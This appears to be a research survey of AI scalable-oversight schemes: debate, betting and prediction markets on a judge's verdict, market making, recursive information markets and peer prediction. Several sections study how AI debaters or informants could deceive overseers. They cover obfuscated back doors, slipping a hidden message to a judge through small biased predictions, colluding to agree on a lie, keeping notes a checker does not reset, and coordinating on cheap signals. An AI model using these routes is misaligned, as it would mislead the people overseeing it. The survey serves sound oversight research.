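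Barnes's objection is serious for the program that the user can't read, because a single bad part is enough to create a back door and make the whole program unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could support the claim that the program is safe with broad test coverage, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test. This should work for ordinary bugs, which tend to show up in many tests, but a back door that opens only on a secret input could pass every test.

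Irving also acknowledged that the protocol needs Bob to have access to whatever Alice knows. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to steer the debate toward arguments that Bob can't counter.

### Rejecting fragile arguments and sampling the rest

Li, Xun and colleagues replaced Bob's probability estimates with a simpler choice in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in these answers, he wins immediately. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on it. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim, and Alice loses if she answered it wrongly.

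Their main example concerns a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Both debaters agree that the assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 such papers and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the majority is actually against her, at most 49 papers can support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance of hitting a lie, or slightly better than one in four. For an exact two-thirds and one-half, the calculation is

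(2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4.

The sensitivity is the inverse of this chance, which is 4.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim among those 50 is enough to overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and a random pick would have only a 1 in 50 chance. He wins by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. An honest Alice who makes the same argument also loses, even if exactly 50 papers do support the assumption. She would need better evidence or a different argument.

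#### Measuring sensitivity

Majority votes are only one way of combining subclaims. For the general case, Li and colleagues use a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more. Every set of answers whose reversal would change Alice's conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight for which this is possible:

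minimise Σ *tᵢ*, subject to Σ *tᵢ* over *B* ≥ 1 for every set *B* that would change the conclusion.

With 66 supporting papers out of 99, reversing any 17 of those answers changes the majority, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. If a conclusion requires all 99 subclaims to be true, each needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 99.

Bob picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the highest sensitivity the protocol allows. He only needs to understand how her answers support the conclusion, not which ones are false, so obfuscating the flaw no longer protects Alice.

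#### The cost of several rounds

When Bob hits a false subclaim, Alice has to defend it with further subclaims, and he again has at least a 1/*ρ* chance of hitting a false one. After *d* rounds, he reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With 99 subclaims per step and three rounds, the full argument has 99³, or 970,299, leaves. If every step has a sensitivity of 4, Bob exposes the lie in about one of every 64 (4³) debates.

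| What the conclusion needs at each step | Sensitivity | Debates per lie exposed, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, with two-thirds claimed | about 4 | about 64 |
| A majority, with 50 of 99 claimed | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims | 99 | 970,299 |

These are averages for the hardest lies to catch. Running 64 debates exposes such a lie about 64% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 293 debates, still a tiny share of the 970,299 leaves. Depth matters as much as sensitivity. Splitting the possible factors of RSA-2048 into two ranges has a sensitivity of only 2, but the argument runs for 1,024 rounds, so Bob's chance is no better than before.

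The theorem assumes that every human ruling on a leaf is correct. If the judge instead makes random mistakes on 1% of leaves, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates, so a single loss would prove little. The overseer would have to estimate how often Alice loses, which is about 1% of the time if she is honest and at least 2.5% if she isn't. Telling these rates apart takes several times as many debates. Predictable mistakes by judges would cause more trouble than random ones.

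#### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, meaning each player does best by being honest whatever the other does. If Alice's claim is true and she has a stable argument for it, she wins every debate by giving correct answers. If her claim is false, Bob's sampling rule gives him the same minimum chance of catching her however she arranges the argument. In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead needs a strategy tailored to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each player has one strategy that always works. Their guarantee also covers each question instead of an average over many.

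However, the incentive can be weak. In the three-round example, an honest Alice wins every debate, but a dishonest Alice may still win 63 out of 64. Training would have to pick up this difference even though debates are also won and lost for other reasons.

Models may also fail to learn a good strategy even when one exists. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) considers debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides. The paper constructs cases in which competing debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters would do so after a fixed number of mistakes. It also shows that a few wrong verdicts can cause several times as many wrong answers, even with the best possible learning method.

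#### Why a cleverer protocol won't do better

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. A black-box protocol can ask what people would answer, but it can't examine how they arrive at the answer. The proof gives the checker every advantage: an honest Bob who works with the judge, and a view of the entire argument. If every step has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and each leaf asks a different question, then for any checker that asks *m* questions there is some alternative set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

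*m*/*ρᵈ*.

A checker with few questions must leave most of the leaves unchecked. Reversing some set of answers among the leaves it rarely checks would change the conclusion. When *ρᵈ* is 64 and the checker asks ten questions, this reversal changes its chance of accepting by at most 16 percentage points. To be right 95% of the time both with and without the reversal, it needs at least 58 questions.

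The lower bound counts both human judgements and the questions Bob answers for himself by predicting what people would say. It is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, which needs only one human judgement, but in which Bob may have to go through all 970,299 leaves before he can point the judge to the right one.

Protocols could escape the bound if they did not have to treat human judgement as a black box. Classical proof systems avoid this for ordinary computations because the checker can use the program's code, but nobody has comparable code for human judgement. Li and colleagues suggest looking for some weaker assumption about how people judge, or for a way to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

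### Checking robust arguments without an opponent

Random sampling of a robust argument doesn't always require a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate relies on one of the two models being truthful. They show how a judge can check a single untrusted model when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. They consider this requirement reasonable because people make mistakes anyway, and suggest meeting it by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. Li and colleagues show that any computation with this kind of robustness also has low sensitivity.

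In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work such checks require by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so that it can't remember earlier questions and tailor its answers to them. In a small test with an image classifier in place of human judgement, the checker consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, even for computations that would otherwise have required up to 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

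### Choosing which truths the judge hears

Even if a debate always ends in the right verdict, a debater can influence the judge's other beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and several sets of true facts would prove it. A debater who wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose the facts that suggest that cause. Every statement is honest and the verdict is correct, but the judge also forms a view about why the bridge is unsafe, which nobody debated.

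Holland and colleagues study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice predicts human answers. Bob's challenge succeeds only if a prediction is off by more than a set tolerance, since honest predictions based on samples are never exact. Alice can therefore shift all her predictions slightly up to convey one message or slightly down to convey another. Each shift is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, and Alice wins almost as often as she would without the shift.

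The judge learns more of the message with every round. For small shifts, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift and *T* is the number of rounds, until the judge has learned the whole message. A shift one-tenth as large needs a hundred times as many rounds to convey the same amount. Long debates let the judge settle larger questions, but they also give Alice more opportunities to convey information through these shifts.

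As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last *N* rounds. Honest sampling errors tend to cancel out in the average, but a steady shift remains. The tolerance can then shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, so averaging over 100 rounds can detect shifts ten times smaller than a single-round check can. However, the judge has to do more work to check the whole window, and the remedy only works against steady numerical shifts. It wouldn't stop the debater in the bridge example from choosing one set of true facts over another.

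## Betting on what a judge will come to believe

Every debate needs a ruling from the judge, so the judge's time limits how many disputes debate can settle. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, also proposed a scheme in which the judge hears only some of the disputes. Alice and Bob bet on what the judge, Judy, would conclude if she heard their arguments. When their odds agree, Judy uses them as an estimate of her own considered opinion. When their odds differ enough, the difference covers the cost of her time to hear the dispute.

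### Paying Judy to listen

Alice wants to convince Judy that a program is safe, and Bob wants to convince her that it isn't. A ticket pays $100 if Judy sides with Alice after hearing them both. Alice thinks she has an 80% chance of winning, so she would pay up to $80 for the ticket. Bob puts Alice's chance at 30% and would sell it for $30. Judy can buy the ticket from Bob, sell it to Alice and keep $50 whatever she later decides. If that covers the cost of a hearing, she holds one. If Alice's figure were 62% and Bob's 58%, the gap would be only $4, and Judy would do better to accept a probability of about 60% without a hearing.

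Very small bets reveal little about what the two sides believe, because both will pay something just for a chance to persuade Judy. Alice might risk ten cents to win one cent, whatever she believes. Judy therefore raises the stakes until the two sides' odds meet or the gap between them earns her enough to pay for her time.

Alice and Bob can also bet on parts of the argument. If Alice sums up a security study in a sentence, Bob can offer one he considers fairer, and they bet on which Judy would find more helpful. Judy either learns the odds or hears this smaller dispute, which can lead to further claims and bets. In Christiano's example, two experts disagree about the number of trees in North America. They split the question by country and then by region, until they are arguing about the trees on a single hill. Judy can settle that question, but she seldom has to, because an expert who knows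 that the other is lying will take the bet.

Judy may use everything she has learned, but she has to read each claim as she would have read it at the start. If Bob calls an algorithm "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning, unless Judy would have understood it that way.

#### A budget of minutes

Christiano suggests replacing dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. The initial supply equals the total time she is willing to spend, and anyone who runs out can make no more claims. With *N* similar claims, the stake on each should be no more than about 1/√*N* of the total supply. *N* even bets of *s* points each typically change a bettor's balance by about *s*√*N* through chance alone, so larger stakes would make the results depend too much on luck.

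With 600 points and 100 claims, the limit is 60 points per claim. Luck could then move a balance by about 600 points, the entire supply, so cautious bettors would stake less. At the limit, the stakes add up to 6,000 points, so Judy's ten hours support bets worth a hundred hours of hearings. This ratio can grow exponentially if each claim rests on further bets.

#### When Alice and Bob agree to mislead her

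Suppose Alice and Bob both know that Judy would call the program unsafe if she heard the evidence, but both quote a 95% chance that she would call it safe. Because their estimates match, Judy believes them without holding a hearing, and she can't tell their agreement from an honest consensus.

Bob could break the agreement by quoting 80%. If the quotes are binding and a $15 gap pays for a hearing, Judy buys the ticket from Bob for $80, sells it to Alice for $95 and finds the program unsafe. Bob gains $80 and Alice loses $95. Alice would therefore pay Bob up to $95 to keep the agreement, and he would accept anything above $80. The zero-sum rewards in debate ruled out such a bribe, but here the bettors can save Judy's fee by agreeing, which rewards them even for agreeing on a lie. Christiano considers this saving an advantage when the bettors are honest, because it encourages them to do more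 research or consult an expert before going to Judy.

Judy could let strangers bet too, so that no pair controls the odds. She could also hear some randomly chosen disputes even when the odds agree.

### Markets on an arbitrator's ruling

Prediction markets, where anyone can buy tickets that pay out if a claim turns out to be true, offer both protections. The economist Robin Hanson proposed them for scientific controversies, where a careful verdict may cost more than all the bets combined. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) describes an "audit lottery" to pay for such a verdict.

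In the simplest case, two people have bet $10 in total on whether it will rain. The judge charges $5, but the rules cap the fee at 10% of the market, or $1. The $10 therefore goes into a gamble with roughly a one-in-five chance of turning it into $50. If the gamble succeeds, 10% of the money pays the judge and every ticket is worth about five times as much. If it fails, the tickets are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. The judge rules on a false claim only a fifth of the time, but with five times as much at stake, so the average penalty hardly changes.

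In principle, a thousand small markets could share one very thorough jury in this way, but risk aversion limits how far this can go. A bettor with a $100 ticket would have to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding $100,000, and Hanson notes that most people value such a chance at less than its average payoff.

The same work gives judges a stake in their own verdicts. Part of the judging fee buys tickets in an "appeals" market, and these tickets pay out if a later and better-funded group of judges would uphold the ruling. The regress continues, but each successive group costs more and sits less often. Bettors can also compare judges before anyone rules. If tickets on the same claim persistently trade at 70% under one judge and 40% under another, bettors expect at least one of the judges to be wrong or biased.

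A related design helps prediction markets settle their results. Somebody has to declare the result of every market, and a platform with thousands of markets can't review each declaration. It could open a second market on whether an arbitrator would uphold the declared result. Most of these would trade near 99%. Arbitrators would rule on a few chosen at random, with uncertain ones more likely to be chosen, and the platform would settle the rest at the market price.

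A declaration might trade at 99% although one trader knows that an arbitrator would overturn it. A ticket against it costs one cent, pays a dollar if an arbitrator hears the case, and is still worth one cent if not. With a 2% chance of a hearing, the ticket is worth about three cents on average (0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 1). That is a good return, but few people may bother, because the profit is only two cents per ticket and buying thousands of them would move the price. The platform could attract more traders by making whoever declares a result bet on it, so that sceptics have someone to bet against. It would also need a minimum rate of hearings for markets at 99%, because choosing cases mainly by uncertainty neglects those in which everyone is mistaken or has agreed to lie.

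*Meta Jury Markets*, a later essay by Hanson, extends the idea to disputes of all kinds. Cheap markets would immediately estimate what a slow, well-funded jury would decide, and a few randomly chosen cases would go to a real jury. The scheme still needs a way to choose which kind of jury should make the final decision. The essay suggests looking first for calibration, meaning that things a jury calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and then for confidence and consistency. Only calibration is checked against what actually happens, so juries that share a prejudice could still be confident and agree with one another perfectly.

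A reader of the essay pointed out that the cases a jury hears may also be unrepresentative. If 1% of defendants insist on a trial for the publicity and juries rightly convict them all, the market will predict conviction for everyone. The other 99% will then accept plea bargains, and every trial will confirm the prediction. The reader proposed denying plea bargains in a random sample of cases. In any such market, the parties must not be able to choose which cases the judge hears.

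### Predicting one researcher's verdicts

In 2019, a team tested the basic idea on Foretold, an online prediction platform. Their judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for fact-checking books. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation, such as the claim that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research.

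The forecasters earned money for improving on the group's combined prediction. They didn't know which claims Van Nostrand would research, so they had reason to take every claim seriously. She chose eight of the ten at random and spent six hours on them. Before reaching a verdict, she could read the forecasters' sources and models but not their predictions. She then saw the predictions and changed none of her verdicts.

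Nineteen forecasters recruited through the organisers' network predicted her verdicts well. Their combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of −0.5, about the same as giving a 70% chance to an event that happens. Her own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which is close to giving such an event a 5% chance. Paid crowdworkers did about as badly as her estimates, but they had less information because nobody had told them whose verdicts they were predicting.

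The successful group cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly and delivered about 73% as much information per unit of cost, which implies it supplied nearly nine-tenths of the information her own research did. Most of that came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been cheaper. The organisers called the project an exploration and added the crowdworkers only after the first round. In two smaller, earlier trials, the predictions of her verdicts were poor.

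Van Nostrand judged 80% of the claims, but the scheme would save time only if she judged a small fraction. If she judged eight claims out of 100, the reward for each would have to be ten times as large to keep the average reward per claim the same. She also read the forecasters' comments, which may have made her easier to predict. Nobody compared her verdicts with an independent answer key, so the scores measure only agreement with her.

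One critic noted that a forecaster who thought Van Nostrand was systematically biased would earn nothing by saying so. The organisers suggested asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as their predictions. Someone who predicts her accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. She could use such disagreements to decide what to re-examine, but the scheme cannot score the forecasters' opinions.

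### Training a model to predict the final opinion

A model could learn to make such forecasts itself. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) proposes training two models together, a predictor and an arguer. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program is safe, the procedure works as follows.

1. The predictor estimates the probability that a human will answer yes at the end.
2. The arguer reads the estimate and writes whatever argument should move it furthest.
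3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the estimate stops changing.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives an opinion.

At every step, training rewards the predictor for how close its estimate is to the human's final opinion, and the arguer for how far it shifts that estimate. Say the predictor starts at 90%. The arguer points out that the program deletes files, and the estimate falls to 35%. The arguer then adds that the program deletes only its own temporary files, and the estimate rises to 85%. A well-trained predictor would account for both arguments in advance and start near 85%, so the arguer would get little reward for making them. After training, users keep the predictor and discard the arguer.

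The scheme is named after market makers, dealers who continually post prices. The predictor posts a price for the human's final opinion, and the arguer profits by finding information that moves the price. A stable price suggests that no remaining argument would change the human's mind.

The arguer must be myopic, optimizing only for the next shift in the estimate. An arguer that planned further ahead could move the estimate from 50% down to 10% with a misleading argument and then up to 90% with the correction, earning 120 points of movement instead of the 40 from going straight to 90%. Hubinger considers the requirement an advantage over debate, in which a model must plan within a debate but not beyond it. Inspectors may find it easier to tell whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. The arguer can also question a saved copy of itself from an earlier step, which should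 help it expose its own earlier lies.

#### NP or PSPACE

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that market making can settle far fewer questions than debate. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, but the human in market making must reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. By analogy with complexity theory, market making reaches only NP, whereas debate reaches PSPACE. For the list of 1,024 numbers, the human would need about a thousand additions instead of ten, because they would have no reason to trust the arguer's claim about half the list.

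Hubinger replied that the arguer could cite the predictor's own answers. The human would accept a total if it equaled the sum of the predictor's answers for the two halves of the list. The human can check a list with a single entry directly. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the arguer can profit by correcting any wrong total for a longer one. A predictor that leaves no profitable corrections must therefore be right at every length. Hubinger argued that the same reasoning extends to every computable problem, which would let market making solve more problems than debate can.

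This reply requires the human to trust answers that nobody has checked, and Shah doubted that training would work under that condition. Many of those answers are wrong early in training. Outside arithmetic, there may be no clear way to break a claim into simpler ones. The predictor might support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", then support the second equation by citing the first. Each step is valid algebra, but the argument is circular. A debater could point out a circle this short. In market making, the hope is that some other argument would break the circle.

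Shah also gave an example in which the estimates might never settle. The human has to estimate how many coins in a large set landed heads, but can look at only one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If the predictor gives the true total at once, the arguer earns no reward. If the arguer reveals random coins one by one, each coin shifts the human's estimate by half a head, and the arguer keeps earning reward. Hubinger answered that a properly myopic arguer would ignore how its own habits shape the predictor's training, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to train such an arguer reliably.

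#### An opinion that stops moving

Even if a model perfectly predicts the human's settled opinion, that opinion may be wrong. Hubinger accepted that some false argument might persuade people more than any true one, even after they had heard every reply. Readers of the proposal suggested other ways to get a stable wrong answer. For instance, an argument could persuade the human to stop reading, so no later argument would have any effect.

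Opinions on difficult questions may also take too long to settle. One reader imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. After a fixed number of arguments, the answer would depend largely on that person's background and temperament. A predictor trained on questions that people settle quickly might still give a confident answer here, and the user couldn't tell that the person's opinion hadn't settled.

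#### Experiments with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a simplified version with language models and no human. One model played both roles, giving an initial probability and then revising it in response to arguments from a copy of itself. This continued for up to ten rounds, or until the last three estimates lay within 0.2 of one another. They tested 16 models on questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared each model's last answer with its first.

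Models in the Qwen family improved most, by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points depending on the dataset. The eight-billion-parameter version gained 11 to 18 points on every dataset. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the GPT models gained an average of 2.7 points and the Llama models gained 5. Both families lost about a point on questions about justice. OpenAI's two open-weight models each got worse on four of the five datasets. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but aren't yet confident in their answers.

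The gains show that a few rounds of criticism can improve a first answer, but the market incentives may not have caused the improvement, since the comparison didn't include a model that reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds. The stopping rule is also so loose that estimates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6 count as settled, although they fall on both sides of even odds. Gho and colleagues assumed that both copies argue in good faith and left deceptive arguers for later work, so the case that matters most for honesty remains untested.

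### Buying information about information

Market making pays for arguments that change an opinion. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows why such payments can reward misleading claims, even when every claim is true and the buyer reads it before paying.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a program contains a back door. A seller knows that the program opens an unexplained network connection, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 40%. The seller also knows an innocent reason why such programs often do this, which would lower the estimate to 20%. These percentages come from the paper, though its example is abstract. If the back door turns out to exist, the logarithmic score for revealing only the first fact is ln(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, and the score for revealing both is ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. The seller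 therefore does better to keep the innocent reason secret.

Averaging over both outcomes makes the contrast sharper. At the moment of sale, the first fact alone seems to the buyer to be worth

0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.31,

while both facts together seem worth only 0.04. But if the real probability in light of both facts is 20%, moving from 10% to 40% was a mistake. Its value is

0.2 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.05,

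so the buyer would have been slightly better off hearing nothing. The payment was highest for the disclosure that did harm.

#### Why simple recursion fails

Before paying for the first fact, the buyer could shop for advice about it, then for advice about that advice, and so on. The simplest scheme uses each level of advice only for the decision directly above it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which this scheme goes wrong.

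A diner can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best, rice is less healthy and raw legumes are toxic. At the first level, sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. At the second level, a seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. Under the simple scheme, the diner can use the fact about boiling only to decide which first-level facts to buy, and no longer has it when choosing a meal, even though it matters for that choice. The best remaining plan is to buy the warning about toxins and eat rice.

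#### Keeping what deeper levels learned

In the recursive inspection protocol that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose, the buyer makes the deepest decision first and the original one last, keeping every fact it buys along the way. A language model acting for the diner looks at all the offers and buys the fact about boiling. Knowing that fact, it then decides which first-level facts to buy. Finally, the diner chooses a meal knowing everything the model has bought, and eats boiled legumes.

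An old problem in selling information is that buyers can't judge its value without seeing it, and have no reason to pay once they have. Using a language model as the buyer solves this, because if the model declines to buy, the user can discard the copy that read the information. A human buyer would still remember it.

The paper proves that, before seeing any offers, a buyer should expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that also forbids using unpaid advice. The proof assumes an ideal reasoner with sound prior beliefs. With hindsight, the buyer always seems to have overpaid, since it could have bought the one useful fact without the advice that led to it. The recursion must also stop at a depth fixed in advance, where the model judges the last offers without further help. A working server runs the protocol, but the paper reports no tests of how well the protocol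 prices information.

### Rewarding informants with hindsight

For training AI systems, where producing new information is expensive, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a different mechanism. Copies of one model speak in turn, each adding a fact about the original question or about what earlier copies said. The process ends when the next copy expects to do no better than stay silent. The human notes which choice seems best after each contribution, and values all the changes at the end:

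reward for contribution *n* = E[*U*(choice after *n*) − *U*(choice before *n*) | everything said] − price of *n*.

Here *U* is the value of a choice to the human. In the back-door example, leaving prices aside, the copy that raised the estimate to 40% with a misleading half-truth now ends up with −0.05, while the copy whose correction brought it down to 20% gets about 0.09.

#### Why the number of informants must stay open

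These rewards aren't zero-sum. They add up to the improvement the human believes has taken place since the start, minus the prices, because the intermediate choices cancel out. A fixed group can therefore earn more by convincing the human that the improvement is larger. Three copies might support one another's story that running a certain program is worth 100 to the user, and collect 100 between them. If everyone knows that only three may speak, nobody can contradict the third.

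If a fourth copy reveals that running the program would leave the user 50 worse off, the user decides against it. The fourth copy then earns 50, and the copy that recommended the program loses 50. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore let the number of informants grow as high as needed, so that the group can never be sure who will speak last. They argue that this should prevent collusion, but they don't prove it. Their other results, like debate, rely on the assumption that each copy pursues only its own reward.

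The paper describes how trained informants would behave under that assumption. The first would offer information that no later copy could profitably challenge once replies to the challenge were taken into account. If several pieces met this standard, it would choose the one the human valued most on first reading. The other copies would stay silent, so the human would read one contribution and take the silence that followed as evidence that it was sound.

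#### When the truth costs too much to defend

That silence can also mean that a better contribution was never worth making. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example with two options, *A* and *B*, where the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The human initially prefers *A*, but *B* is better. One fact that takes little effort to produce shows that *B* is better. A second, also easy to produce, seems to refute the first. A third refutes the second, but producing it takes effort valued at 100.

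If the cheap facts cost 0.1 each, the rewards work out as follows.

| Contribution | Effect on the choice | Reward if nobody replies further |
|---|---|---|
| First fact | *A* to *B* | 0.9 |
| Second fact | *B* back to *A* | 0.9, leaving the first informant with −1.1 |
| Third fact | *A* to *B* again | −99 |

Nobody will spend 100 to earn 1, so the second fact would go unanswered. The first informant foresees this and says nothing. The human then chooses *A*, even though every copy knows that *B* is better and none of them has lied.

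Obfuscated arguments in debate exploit the difficulty of finding a flaw in a false claim, whereas here the difficulty is in defending a true one. For example, a warning that one of a program's components is compromised might be correct, but someone could defeat it simply by replying that the component passed its standard tests, if only a full audit would show what the tests missed.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the human's loss cannot exceed some measure of the cost of defending the correct information. Such a limit would be of little use in their example, where the defence costs a hundred times as much as the decision is worth. It would be more useful for a decision worth 10,000, because an informant could spend 100 on the defence and still make a large profit. For smaller decisions, a user could subsidise the defence, but would first have to know that there was a true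 claim worth defending.

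## Peer prediction: paying for agreement instead of truth

Debates and bets on a judge's opinion still require the judge to hear some disputes, but peer prediction works without a judge or an answer key. An operator asks several people the same question and pays each according to how their report relates to the others'. Economists developed the idea for things like product reviews, where nobody will ever publish the right answer, and researchers have since used it to score language models.

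Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the method partly to avoid a regress. On the news site Slashdot, moderators rated readers' comments and meta-moderators rated the moderators' ratings. Miller and colleagues objected that meta-moderators also need a reason to be careful and honest, so the extra layer only moves the problem up a level. Scoring the moderators against one another removes the extra layer, but it makes the checking circular, because each moderator is checked against others who are checked the same way.

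### Turning a report into a forecast

Paying people only for agreeing can reward lying. Suppose half of all products are good and half are bad, and customers have a good experience with 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. A customer who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next customer will have a good one. If the payment is for matching the next customer's report, this customer does better by falsely reporting a good experience.

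Miller and colleagues instead treat each report as a forecast. The operator works out what someone with that experience should expect another customer, the reference rater, to report. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the reference rater's actual report:

ln P(reference rater's report | own report).

A report of "bad" becomes a forecast with a 54% chance of "good", and a report of "good" becomes one with a 71% chance. The customer with the bad experience can therefore expect

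honest: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69
lying: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75.

An honest report now earns slightly more than a false one. The operator can add a constant to make the payments positive, or multiply them to cover the effort of writing a review. Customers don't have to do this arithmetic, but they and the operator must share beliefs about how common good products are and how often each kind disappoints. For a customer with different beliefs, a false report might give a forecast closer to their own.

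Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, spares the operator from having to know these percentages. Respondents must still share a prior, meaning the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence, but the operator learns what they expect by asking them. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

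where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. An answer therefore pays well when it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

To see why this favours honesty, suppose half of all programs are safe, and a large number of reviewers each independently reach the right verdict 80% of the time. A reviewer who thinks a program is unsafe expects 68% of the others to agree (0.8² + 0.2²). One who thinks it is safe expects only 32% to call it unsafe. If the program is unsafe, 80% of reviewers call it unsafe, but the average prediction was about 58.5%, so "unsafe" scores about 0.313 and "safe" about −0.621. If the program is safe, the two scores swap. A reviewer who is 80% sure the program is unsafe can expect to score about 0.13 for saying so and −0.43 for lying.

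Prelec's guarantee requires an unlimited number of respondents, though later versions work with as few as three. In both his scheme and peer prediction, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning each person does best to be honest if everyone else is, but it is not the only equilibrium.

### What Alice and Bob can agree on

Suppose Alice and Bob are two of these reviewers, and the operator pays each 1 whenever their verdicts match. If both are honest, they match when both are right or both are wrong, and each earns an average of 0.68. If both always say "safe", each earns 1. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because Alice has no reason to look at the program as long as Bob always says "safe".

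Multi-task mechanisms deal with this by comparing reports on many programs. The simplest version pays

(match rate on the same program) − (match rate on different programs).

Honest reviewers call half the programs safe, so Alice's verdict on one program matches Bob's verdict on another half the time. Honest reviewers therefore earn 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. Reviewers who always say "safe" earn 1 − 1 = 0, because their verdicts match whichever programs the operator compares.

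But Alice and Bob may both notice something irrelevant, such as whether a program's name has an even number of letters. If half the names do, they can say "safe" for those and "unsafe" for the rest. Their answers then always match on the same program and match half the time on different programs, which earns 0.5.

| What both reviewers report | Payment for matching | Payment after subtracting matches across programs |
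|---|---|---|
| Their honest verdict | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| "Safe" every time | 1 | 0 |
| The irrelevant feature | 1 | 0.5 |
| The opposite of their honest verdict | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The payment depends on how well two reviewers' reports predict each other. They can do so because both reviewers examined the same program carefully, but they do so even better if both only glanced at its name. Shared mistakes also raise the payment. Two copies of one model that are right 80% of the time and always make the same errors would earn 0.5, nearly three times as much as two independent reviewers with the same accuracy.

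Checking Alice's and Bob's reports only against each other is circular. Agreement can show that they have information in common, but someone has to compare the reports with the programs to learn what that information is about. Markets that settle on their own prices and token votes that reward voters for siding with the majority have the same weakness.

### Which equilibrium pays most

Designers of multi-task mechanisms hoped to make honesty the equilibrium that pays everyone best, so that a group would have no reason to prefer another. Their proofs assumed that each rater has only one private piece of information about each item. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their main example is students grading one another's essays, where judging quality takes effort but length and formatting are visible at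 a glance.

Some peer prediction mechanisms score raters only against each other, without advance knowledge of how the raters' information is distributed, and work for any group of three or more. For every such mechanism, there are situations in which honest reporting pays everyone less than reporting some shared signal that takes little effort to observe.

The proof starts with two kinds of information that the mechanism can elicit, where reporting the first pays at least as well as reporting the second. The mechanism can't distinguish a case where the first is the essay's formatting and the second is its quality from the reverse. In the case where the first is formatting, reporting it pays at least as well as reporting quality. Since judging quality also takes effort, every student is better off reporting the formatting.

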